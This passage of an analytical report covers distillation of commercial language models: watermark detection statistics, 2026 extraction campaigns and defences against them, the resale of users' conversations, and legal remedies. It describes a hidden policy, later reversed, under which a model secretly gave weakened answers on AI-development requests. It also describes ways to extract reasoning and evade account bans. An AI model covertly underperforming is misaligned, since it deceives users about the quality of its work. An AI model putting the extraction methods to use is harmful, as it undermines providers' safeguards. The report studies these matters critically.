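| 1 | Watermark | The student learned from a substantial amount of text written with the key | Mixing and further training can hide it |
| 2 | Canary string | The student was exposed to a particular string | A trainer can delete it, and others can copy it |
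| 3 | Dataset inference | The student finds this dataset unusually predictable | Depends on a well-matched comparison set |
| 4 | Fingerprint | The student behaves unusually like the teacher | Shared training data has the same effect |
| 5 | Wrong maker's name | Some training text mentioned another company's model | Web pages are enough to cause it |

Finding a canary in a student model can be as hard to explain by chance as finding a watermark. The watermark is stronger evidence of substantial training on the teacher's text, because a few stray web pages could teach a student a canary but not a detectable watermark. Without logs, detecting a watermark requires the teacher's text to make up at least several per cent of the fine-tuning data.

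### What weakens the signal

Paraphrasing damages a watermark because each token's score depends on the tokens before it. A token keeps its score only if it and all the preceding tokens that set its green list are unchanged. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, this holds for 0.75³, or 42%, of positions when two preceding tokens set the list, and for 0.75⁵, or 24%, when four do. With four, a passage that originally scored z = 4.9 would score about 1.2 on average.

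According to OpenAI figures reported by Rijo, the company's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages when it aims for a 1% false-positive rate, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. That makes it unreliable for checking a single essay but more useful for checking a dataset, because it would flag about 170 of 1,000 edited passages, compared with about 10 of 1,000 unmarked ones. Fully rewriting the text with another model can hide a dataset's origin, and it also reduces how much of the watermark a student model can learn.

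Mixing marked data with unmarked data has a similar effect on the student. If the excess of green tokens is roughly proportional to the marked share of the training data, a student that would write 27% green tokens after training only on marked text would write 25.2% if a tenth of the data were marked. The tester would then need about 1.2 million tokens instead of 11,700. Chang and colleagues' detector performed at chance when 10% or less of the data was marked, and caught more than 90% of students once the share reached 75%.

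Some text leaves little room for a watermark. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. The company expects less marking in code than in ordinary prose because changing an exact term often breaks the program, though the mark can still appear in comments and other arbitrary choices. Much of what rival developers want from Claude is its skill at software work, so the most valuable outputs may carry the weakest mark. Lowering the temperature, which makes the model choose its most likely tokens more often, also weakens the mark. When Chang and colleagues lowered their teacher model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, detection fell from 99% to 51% at a 1% false-positive rate with three preceding tokens.

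Further training on human text weakens the mark without necessarily removing it. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student a second time on human-written conversations, the p-value from a test with access to the weights rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still very strong evidence. The evidence also depends on the language used for testing. Students trained on English text gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English, but only about 0.008 in the weakest of the other languages. Sander and colleagues combined the separate p-values into one with Fisher's method, a standard technique. A provider that reported only the lowest p-value would exaggerate its evidence.

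### Secret keys and outside checks

A watermark's key must stay secret. Someone who learned it could remove the mark, or write text that carries it and publish that text as a dataset. Models trained on that dataset would then appear to be copies of the provider's. An attacker might also infer parts of the pattern from many outputs.

Because the detection key is secret, an accused company can't check the accusation. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some others, but the detector tests text for signs that Claude wrote it, not models for signs of distillation. Outsiders without the key have had little success even at determining whether a model marks its text, which is a simpler problem.

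Desyatirikov tested Claude for a watermark. In the test, a model completes a sentence that ends in a string of digits by choosing one of four words. If a watermark is active, the digits should shift the choice in the same direction regardless of the rest of the sentence. A published version of the test found no such shift in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as marked. A redesigned test found a shift, but the model refused 44% of the prompts and the refusals varied with the digits, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed beforehand.

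In November, after Anthropic had added Claude Sonnet 5 to its list, Desyatirikov ran the same prompts on it again. The shift had grown from 0.12 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is good evidence that the test was detecting the watermark. But the test found nothing in Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also newly marked. It also flagged an unmarked open-weight model in five trials out of five, because that model already had a bias toward certain digits. An accused company could do no better with such a test and could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

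An independent auditor could run the provider's detector and report the result without revealing the key. The provider should also publish a cryptographic hash of the key before any test. Otherwise the provider could try 1,000 keys on a model that was never trained on the data and present the best-scoring one, which would have a p-value of about 0.001 by chance.

### False accusations

The formula for z treats every token as a separate draw, but a repeated phrase gives the same result every time. Suppose a student that wasn't trained on marked data writes 10,000 tokens, and 400 of them are the same word after the same two words, as in a stock opening to an answer. If that word happens to be green, all 400 are green. With a normal 25% among the other 9,600 tokens, the total is 2,800 instead of 2,500, and z is about 6.9, which looks like overwhelming evidence but comes from a single random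 choice.

To avoid false positives, testers must count each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. They must also skip sequences that appear in their own prompts, since a student model can copy green tokens (those the watermark favors) from a watermarked question. Sander and colleagues tested students that had never trained on marked text. Without the two rules, the average p-value through an API was below 10⁻³⁰, so every such student would have been wrongly flagged. With them, it was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

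The watermarking method can also bias the test. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* warns that the calculation is valid only if the watermark acts on each token. If someone instead writes several versions of a passage and keeps the one with the most green tokens, those tokens are also ones the generating model found likely. A student model with similar word preferences will predict them too, and so score above chance even if it never trained on the marked text.

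Testing many models can lead to false accusations even when each test is sound. With a threshold of p = 0.001, a provider that tests 1,000 innocent models will flag about one on average, and the chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that chance at about 1%, the provider needs a threshold of 0.01 ÷ 1,000, or 10⁻⁵, for each model. Tests of the same model in several subjects and languages also count towards the total.

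The chance that a flag is correct also depends on the share of distilled copies the detector catches. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 models are distilled copies and the provider uses the 0.001 threshold. The method of Chang and colleagues, which detects 45% of copies, would flag 4 or 5 of them and about one model that is not a copy, so roughly four flags in five would be correct. The older method detects only 1.3% of copies, so the provider would expect 0.13 correct flags for each false one. About eight flags in nine would then be wrong, although the false-positive rate is the same.

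The decoy method needs more decoys to meet a stricter threshold. With 999 decoys, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and a threshold of 10⁻⁵ requires 99,999. Chang and colleagues used answers to 512 questions for each key, so the provider would have to generate about 51 million answers, though it could reuse them for later suspects. Repeating the original test with new questions takes less computation but is less reliable, because a coincidence between an innocent model's habits and the key may recur. A provider that changes its key from time to time can test for each key separately.

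Even a correct detection doesn't show who took the text. Anthropic's watermark carries no information about the customer, so it can't link a student model to an account. The developer may have downloaded a public dataset without knowing that Claude wrote it, or bought conversations from a reseller. A company might have trained on its own manuals after translating them with Claude, and those translations are marked because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises a similar concern about press releases that people write and Claude tidies up, although Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too few of Claude's words to detect.

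After a positive test, a provider should therefore search its logs for the accounts that requested the text. If it finds them, the logs can show who collected the answers and which terms applied. Otherwise, it has evidence that a student model was trained on its model's outputs, but not that the student's developer broke an agreement.

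## Limiting bulk extraction from commercial models

A watermark can reveal copying only after a student model has learned from the text, so providers also try to stop rivals from collecting large numbers of answers. Providers' public complaints in 2026 are the best evidence of how developers build private datasets from commercial models, though most of that evidence comes from the providers themselves.

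### The 2026 disclosures

Three American providers made accusations within 11 days in February 2026. OpenAI sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of free-riding on American models. Google published a threat report describing a campaign of about 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning traces. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Analysts then argued over these exchanges, which averaged roughly 670 per account.

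Anthropic attributed the campaigns by comparing internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their services. Metadata from one campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

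Anthropic made much larger accusations in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September. The report covers seven developers based in China and gives counts for five. The counts span different periods, so the daily averages below make them easier to compare.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
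| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |
| SenseTime | No count | No count | No count |
| MiniMax | No count | No count | No count |

The five counts add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. On an average day in July, DeepSeek sent more than five times as many requests as Anthropic attributed to it in the entire February disclosure.

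The exchange totals, however, overstate the size of the datasets that came out of these campaigns, because an exchange is not the same as a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already extracted, and that several of the developers used Claude to grade answers. Lambert had written in Interconnects in February that most distillation is fairly benign and uses many tokens to refine existing data into a few good training tokens. The totals also leave out any extraction that Anthropic missed and any data that the developers bought.

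AI CERTs, a certification company, reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded to the February accusations and that no independent forensic report had verified Anthropic's indicators. Anthropic holds the logs, so outsiders can't check whether some of the requests it attributes to a developer came from other customers of the same reseller. A false accusation against named companies would hurt Anthropic, which gives its attributions some weight, but they are still one party's account. Fortune (2026) discussed the accusations alongside Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books, which has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

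### The market in users' conversations

Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China. People there can reach it through a proxy service, a business that opens accounts under false identities and forwards its customers' requests to the provider. According to Anthropic, many of these services save the conversations without their customers' knowledge, and some earn additional money by selling them to AI developers.

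This trade matters more for dataset governance than the direct campaigns do, because the buyer receives a finished synthetic training dataset. It pairs questions from users doing real work with answers from a strong teacher model. Even if a provider banned every account the buyer controlled, the purchase could still go ahead, because the conversations came from accounts that other people were using.

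Anthropic says that the training data of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, included transcripts bought from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services between users and Claude. It also says that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company that did not disclose the connection. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own.

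Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax built the service to harvest conversations for training. That is plausible but not certain. A reseller might offer only American models because those are the ones its customers can't buy officially. The hidden ownership is more suspicious than the choice of models, but neither shows what MiniMax did with the conversations.

The people who wrote the questions are harmed separately, because a contract or medical letter they paste into one of these services goes into a dataset that strangers can buy. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on the results. It says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi.

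Those conversations included names, email addresses, company data and live passwords. One user uploaded camera records that tracked a person around Chengdu. That person had no dealings with Moonshot or Anthropic and no chance to object. Anthropic thinks the practice probably breaks privacy law and the developers' own terms. Its description shows that its investigators examined some of the relayed material, so its staff had access to details from users who had not chosen to deal with Anthropic.

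Anyone offered a large set of real conversations with a commercial model should ask the seller for evidence that the users agreed to the sale. Conversations that span many languages and occupations are a warning sign if the seller doesn't explain how they recruited the users. Hosting platforms can ask uploaders for the same evidence.

Providers have some responsibility for the demand for proxy services. If Anthropic sold access to Claude in China, fewer people would need a proxy, and resellers would have fewer conversations to log. Anthropic withholds access for national security reasons, which it would have to weigh against the privacy of people who will find a way to use Claude anyway.

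### How providers defend their models

Anthropic describes the sign of extraction as tens of thousands of variations on one request, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill. A provider cannot identify extraction from a single request for a careful data analysis. Providers train classifiers to detect both the larger pattern and prompts that try to make the model write out its private reasoning. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

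Providers close accounts when the evidence of extraction is strong enough. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began. Banning individual accounts doesn't stop extraction for long, because resellers open new ones. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's accounts together.

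Identity checks make it harder to replace a banned account. Anthropic can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had used most. These checks work against fake customers but are much less useful when someone has stolen a real customer's login.

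Other defences make the collected text less valuable. Anthropic shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace. In its experiment, this lowered the scores of distilled student models from 80.4% to 71.8%. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction on how customers can use the encrypted full trace. In a long conversation, the customer's software sends back the earlier messages and Claude's encrypted reasoning with every request. The API now checks that the system prompt, tools and messages are the same ones that produced the reasoning, and returns an error if they aren't.

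The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created the encrypted reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use it. This makes resold transcripts less valuable, since Claude ignores encrypted reasoning sent from the buyer's account, though the visible answers keep their full value.

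Charging for failed attempts also makes extraction more expensive. According to 许, accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Suppose each attempt costs c and a share s of attempts succeeds. If blocked requests cost as much as answered ones, the average price of a success is

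c ÷ s

If the provider charges c for every request, including blocked ones, each success costs 10c when one attempt in ten succeeds and 100c when one in a hundred does. When blocked requests were free, each success cost c regardless of the failure rate. An honest customer whose requests fail at the permitted rate pays for at most one unusable answer in a thousand.

### Outputs that train poorly

A provider could also change its model's answers so that a student model learns less from them. In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards of this kind that would not make Claude worse for legitimate customers. It gave no details, but academic researchers have published methods, including antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025.

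The provider doesn't know which student a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, with parameters θ. Let ℓ(θ) be the stand-in's loss on a task such as mathematics, so that a higher ℓ means worse performance. Training the stand-in on a token x moves θ in the direction ∇log p_θ(x), which changes the loss in proportion to the overlap between that direction and ∇ℓ(θ). The teacher then chooses its next token with a probability proportional to

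p_T(x) · exp(λ ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p_θ(x))

where p_T(x) is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token and λ sets the strength of the effect. Tokens that would make the stand-in worse at mathematics become more likely. A token that the teacher considers nearly impossible stays unlikely unless λ is large.

As λ grows, the teacher makes more mistakes, so honest customers get worse answers. The protection is also uncertain, because a rival's student may learn differently from the stand-in. Both problems are smaller for reasoning traces than for final answers, since customers care less about odd wording in the reasoning than in the answer. But providers that show customers only summaries of the reasoning already hide most of it.

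### Anthropic's October results

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published what it called early evidence that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. 许 reports that the classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1% and performs nearly as well as the safeguards that keep Claude from helping with biological weapons.

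These are large improvements, but the figure measures only the reasoning that Anthropic can see distillers taking. It would fall if a developer switched to buying transcripts or to using accounts that Anthropic hasn't connected to that developer, who might still be getting plenty of data. The figure also doesn't measure how good the resulting students are, and the *CoT-Proxy* experiments found that a student can learn a great deal from visible actions and short summaries.

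Even if defences blocked most extraction, enough could get through for a determined developer. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Cutting that by 90% would leave about 300,000 a day, and cutting it by 99% would leave about 30,000. DeepSeek fine-tuned its distilled models on about 800,000 examples, which a developer could collect in about three days at the higher rate or 27 days at the lower one. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that every day matches the peak and every exchange is a usable example. Still, it suggests that the defences would delay a well-funded rival by weeks and would barely slow someone who wanted only the 1,000 traces that s1 needed.

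In the clearest case of a defence working, the distiller switched to other models. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable and gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's leading model, which they judged less well protected. Anthropic warned in October that one provider's efforts could achieve nothing if distillers switched models, and it urged other developers and hosting services to adopt similar defences.

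### How many blocks are mistaken

Like dataset screening, a classifier that blocks requests raises many false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose a provider handles a million requests, 1,000 of them from distillers, and its classifier blocks 90% of the distillers' requests and 0.1% of the rest. It blocks 900 requests from distillers and 999 from honest customers, so more than half of its blocks are mistakes.

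In general, if distillers send a share π of all requests, and the classifier has detection rate d and false-positive rate f, then

share of blocks that are correct = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

The result depends heavily on π, as the table shows for the same classifier.

| Distillers' requests per million | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
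| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

As a provider drives distillers away, mistakes will make up a growing share of its remaining blocks. If distillers sent only 1,000 requests in a million, the provider would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01% to keep nine blocks in ten correct.

A single flagged request is thus weak grounds for closing an account, but many flags on one account are much stronger evidence. An honest business that sends 1,000 requests a day would collect about one false flag a day. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged about 860 requests per account, which would produce about 770 flags at a 90% detection rate. If false flags were independent, the honest business would have about a one in nine million chance of reaching ten in a day, so a provider could ban accounts that reach ten with little risk of banning honest customers.

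The classifier's mistakes are not independent, though. A tutoring company that asks Claude to show every step of thousands of mathematics solutions may be flagged repeatedly, and so may a researcher running a large benchmark, as AI CERTs points out. These customers need a person to review their cases and a way to appeal. Counting flags per account can also miss real extraction. Moonshot's relayed requests averaged fewer than six a day per account across 5,380 accounts, so a provider has to group accounts by shared payment details, timing or infrastructure to detect a pattern.

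### What the defences cost

许 reports that Anthropic has given up what it calls meaningful revenue by refusing to sell distillers trillions of tokens. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion is worth $5 million. Anthropic remarked that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, since defences cost money and distillers are paying customers. Policy staff therefore have good reason not to rely on every provider to follow Anthropic's example voluntarily.

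Honest developers have had to change their software. Many programs that run long conversations replace early messages with a summary to save tokens, insert reminders, or add and remove tools. Under preserved thinking, these edits can now cause an error. Anthropic offers its own features for summarizing early messages and for changing tools mid-conversation, both still in beta testing when it described them. Developers can also drop the affected reasoning so that the request goes through, but Claude may then use significantly more tokens, so Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap.

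Under the restriction, people who use Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything, but companies that have built competing agent software on the API may have to rewrite part of it. The restriction probably also benefits Anthropic commercially by steering developers towards its own tools. Anthropic limited the disruption by starting with new accounts, although developers with older accounts lose their exemption when they move to Fable 5.2.

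### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

The worst-received restriction of 2026 was hidden from customers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety. In a passage that Willison (2026) reprints, Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the software for very large training runs. Claude would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answers by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or applying a small fine-tuned add-on, without telling the user.

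Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. They were separate from its measures against distillation, which the same passage said would be visible. But Anthropic justified the limits partly by its terms of service, which already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, so it was enforcing a contract by technical means without telling the users affected.

Researchers objected at once. Lambert called the policy "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, and others feared that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably. Fortune (2026) summarised the main complaint: people expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them it won't. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about the pace of AI development should stop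 using its own best model for that work and let everyone else use it.

Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, and *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes its explanation. According to Anthropic, users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic had chosen a hidden safeguard for that reason, "and that was the wrong tradeoff". It apologised and said users should be able to see which safeguards are in place, and why.

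Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. Flagged requests in its apps now go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, and the API returns a reason for refusing. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company defended the remaining limits by citing its terms and the need to protect America's lead in advanced chips. The reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's objection, which applies equally to a visible limit.

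Anthropic was right to withdraw the hidden version, and the change especially helps people who make datasets. An author who collected answers on a restricted subject would have unknowingly stored deliberately weakened text under the name of Claude Fable 5. Any test would have underestimated what the data adds, and the provenance record would have been misleading. With the visible version, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers who opt in to automatic fallback can see the switch in the API's response. They can therefore record which model wrote each row.

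The same objection applies to altering outputs to make them less useful for training other models. A provider that did this without telling customers would also be giving them worse text than they had paid for. It could avoid the deception by disclosing that it uses such a method, and on which models, while keeping the settings secret.

### Data already collected

None of these defences can recall text that has left the provider's servers. Closing an account stops new answers, but the developer keeps the ones it already has and can copy, clean or sell them. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. Deleting the transcripts now would not change those models.

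Encrypted reasoning is a partial exception. Because it is restricted to the original account, a developer's transcripts become harder to exploit once Anthropic bans that account, if no one has yet read their reasoning. The restriction does not protect visible answers or reasoning that someone has already extracted.

MiniMax's switch to a new model within a day suggests that developers strongly prefer recent outputs, but old data stays useful to anyone training a model weaker than the one that generated it. A provider that wants copies of that data deleted has to pursue the people and platforms that hold them.

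## Enforcing terms in court and on hosting platforms

A provider that wants published answers deleted, or wants to recover money, has to go to court or persuade the site hosting the file to take it down. Its chances depend mostly on whom it pursues.

Suppose A, a developer, has a paid account with a model provider. The provider's terms, like Anthropic's commercial terms, forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs or to support others who do. A collects 200,000 coding answers and publishes them on Hugging Face under a permissive licence. B, a start-up that has never had an account with the provider, downloads the file and trains a model on it. C, a software company, builds B's model into a product.

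No provider is known to have sued over facts like these. In December 2024, Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, wrote in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that model developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something). Variant's *License to Distill*, a 2026 analysis by a venture fund that openly favours distillation, still treats such a suit as hypothetical. Predictions of how a court would rule therefore rest on cases about scraping websites, reverse engineering and licensed data.

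### Contract claims

A registered user accepts the terms by clicking a button at sign-up, and American courts routinely enforce such agreements. The provider has a weaker case against someone who never logged in. In Meta v. Bright Data (2024), a judge rejected Meta's claim against a company that had collected public pages from Facebook and Instagram without using an account.

People who receive a synthetic dataset secondhand and never agreed to the model provider's terms can't be sued for breaching them. Some contract terms can follow a particular object, such as a copy of a program, to its later owners. But Henderson and Lemley point out that providers disclaim ownership of their models' outputs and attach nothing to the text that could bind whoever receives it next.

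If B asked A to collect the answers, however, the provider could sue B for inducing A to break the contract, but it would need evidence of the arrangement, such as messages or payments. Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax secretly owned the reseller that held the accounts would fit this pattern. A start-up that found a public file by searching for "coding dataset" would not have induced anyone to break a contract.

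The contract that matters for C is the one with B. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, an article in a legal newsletter, suggests that anyone buying a model should make the seller promise that it used no outputs in breach of another company's terms, and cover any resulting claims. The article concedes that this promise offers little protection if the seller has no money or doesn't know where its data came from. B may not know, because it relied on A's label.

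Even against A, the provider has to prove a loss. Contract damages aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Suppose A's answers averaged 2,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens. A paid

200,000 × 2,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $6,000

If A had obeyed the terms, A would have bought none of these answers, so the provider made money from the breach on this transaction. Any loss has to come from customers who chose C's product. The provider would need to show that these customers would otherwise have bought from it rather than from another rival, and that they would not have chosen C's product without the 200,000 answers. The second point depends on the dataset's marginal gain, which is hard to measure even in a laboratory with access to the student model.

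An injunction ordering A to take the file down would be more useful than money, but it would not stop B from keeping its copy or C from selling its product.

### When copyright law displaces the contract

A provider that proves a breach and a loss may still fail because of preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Contract claims arise under state law, and the US Copyright Act bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. The bar can apply even when nobody holds a copyright in the material, because copyright law deliberately leaves facts and ideas free to use, and a state-law claim that restricted them would defeat that purpose.

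The leading case for enforcing a licence on data that copyright doesn't protect is ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996). ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on disc, under a licence that restricted buyers to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online for paying customers. The appeals court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, but it upheld the licence because a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the people who made it. On this reasoning, copyright law almost never displaces a contract claim, and someone who agreed to a dataset's licence and broke it would be liable for the breach.

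X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024) points the other way. X, formerly Twitter, sued a company that had collected public posts and sold them. Judge William Alsup accepted that the express words of the Copyright Act usually don't override contracts, but held that X's claims conflicted with the Act's purposes. X was trying to exclude others from posts that its users owned. Its terms would also have overridden fair use, which allows some copying without permission, and restricted material that copyright law leaves free, such as user names and "likes". Alsup contrasted these take-it-or-leave-it terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of people, with a bargain between two sophisticated companies.

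AI providers are in a closely parallel position, because they assign their models' answers to the customer and then use standard terms to control what the customer does with them. A could also cite Genius v. Google (2022), in which the appeals court in New York threw out a lyrics website's contract claim against Google for copying transcriptions of songs that the website didn't own.

The outcome may depend on where the provider sues. According to *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), copyright law never displaces contract claims in five of the federal appeals circuits, including the Seventh, which decided ProCD. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, presumes that copyright law does displace them, while the Ninth, which covers California, presumes that it doesn't. Henderson and Lemley are less sure about the Ninth and group the Sixth with the Second. Anthropic's commercial terms choose California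 law for every customer outside Europe, so a suit against A could well end up in the Ninth Circuit, whose position the scholars disagree about.

Clauses about access are safer than clauses about training, because a ban on fake accounts or shared passwords regulates conduct rather than copying. But X also lost its access claim against Bright Data. The judge accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data, but dismissed the claim because "[a] breach of contract without damage is not actionable" and the only loss X had adequately described came from the copying and sale of data.

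A promise to pay is safer still, because courts that otherwise readily displace contracts have let claims for an agreed payment proceed. A provider could sell a training licence at a stated price and sue customers who trained without paying it. This would also solve most of the damages problem, but only against people who had accepted the terms.

### Whether output restrictions are a mirage

Henderson and Lemley conclude that most restrictions on AI outputs would be hard to enforce in court, and that bans on training competing models are the least likely to survive. Besides preemption, they rely on antitrust law. A company may usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it sells to everyone on condition that no buyer competes. In Crowder v. LinkedIn (2024), a judge allowed a claim to proceed alleging that LinkedIn gave access to its data interface only to companies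 that promised not to compete.

They also think bans on competition should fail, partly because providers defend their own training on other people's web pages as fair use. Bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating people or writing malicious code, have a better chance of being upheld, in their view, because they concern safety more than copying. They still prefer legislation, because a provider enforces its terms when that suits its business, which may mean suing competitors before it sues people who make abusive images.

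One reply is that courts usually enforce contracts. Variant cites law professor Guy Rub's review of four decades of decisions, which found that most did not hold contract claims preempted. The recent defeats involved websites that anyone could read for free. A paid API account, with obligations on both sides, looks much more like an ordinary contract. Alsup's ruling is also a single trial judge's decision, and the parties settled in June 2025 before any appeal.

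The antitrust argument is weaker for a similar reason. A would have to prove that the clause harms competition in the market as a whole, which would be difficult with several large providers and good open-weight models available.

These replies would be awkward for Anthropic, because it has argued the opposite. When Reddit sued it for scraping posts in breach of the site's user agreement, Anthropic moved the case to federal court, claiming that copyright law preempted Reddit's claims. On 30 March 2026 the federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to a California state court. The ruling decided only which court should hear the case, and Anthropic has since repeated its preemption argument in the state court. If Anthropic sued A, the Reddit ruling would help it, but A would quote Anthropic's own filings against it.

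Developers who depend on scraping have a general reason to avoid suing to enforce their own terms, because a win would strengthen the terms that other websites could enforce against them, and a loss would leave their own terms worthless.

The Mirage argument is strong as applied to B and C, because a contract can't bind them whether or not its terms are preempted. It is less convincing as applied to A, particularly if A knowingly broke the terms of a paid account. The clause also has some effect without a court. A provider can close A's account the same day, and large companies with lawyers tend to obey terms that no court has tested.

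Disputes over signed data licences may provide more guidance. In November 2025 the legal database company Fastcase sued Alexi, which uses AI to write legal research memos, for breach of a data licence and misappropriation of trade secrets. According to the law firm Proskauer (2025), Alexi replied that its use was consistent with the agreement and the companies' past dealings. A decision would show how courts interpret a negotiated licence when the data ends up in an AI product, but it would be less informative about terms that users accept with a click.

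### Copyright in the answers

A copyright claim would be far more powerful than a contract claim because copyright binds people who never agreed to anything, including B and C. But there is probably no copyright to enforce, since US law protects only works of human authorship. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a machine can't be an author, and the Copyright Office's position is that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the response. Some scholars argue that the programmer or the prompt writer contributes enough to claim copyright in the response, but no provider has won on that theory.

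Even if rights in the answers existed, the provider would no longer hold them, because Anthropic's terms assign its rights, "if any", to the customer. The owner would be A, who put the file on a public site under a permissive licence.

The provider could argue instead that the answers derive from its model's weights, but the weights are the product of an automated process, and copyright doesn't extend to a process or method of operation. Arguing that A broke a digital lock by using prompts to get past the model's refusals wouldn't help either, because the Copyright Office decided in 2024 that this doesn't count as circumvention.

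Copyright can protect human-written text in the file, such as questions taken from a forum or corrections written by paid tutors. It may also give A thin protection for a creative selection and arrangement of the rows. The owners of the human-written text could sue B, who would probably plead fair use. In 2025 judges accepted that defence in cases against Anthropic and Meta over training generative models on books. Another judge rejected it in Thomson Reuters v. Ross, where a start-up had copied Westlaw's human-written case summaries to train a competing research tool. Ross has appealed.

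The lack of copyright also weakens the licences that dataset authors choose. Creative Commons licences impose no conditions on material in the public domain. If A had published the answers for non-commercial use only, B could have argued that the restriction applied only to the human contributions. Authors can enforce a restriction more reliably by having users accept it as a contract before downloading, as in a gated release, though the contract wouldn't bind anyone who got a copy from those users.

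### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and forbids others to acquire it by "improper means". The federal statute counts misrepresentation as improper but not reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. Whether mass querying is improper therefore depends on whether it is closer to misrepresentation or to reverse engineering.

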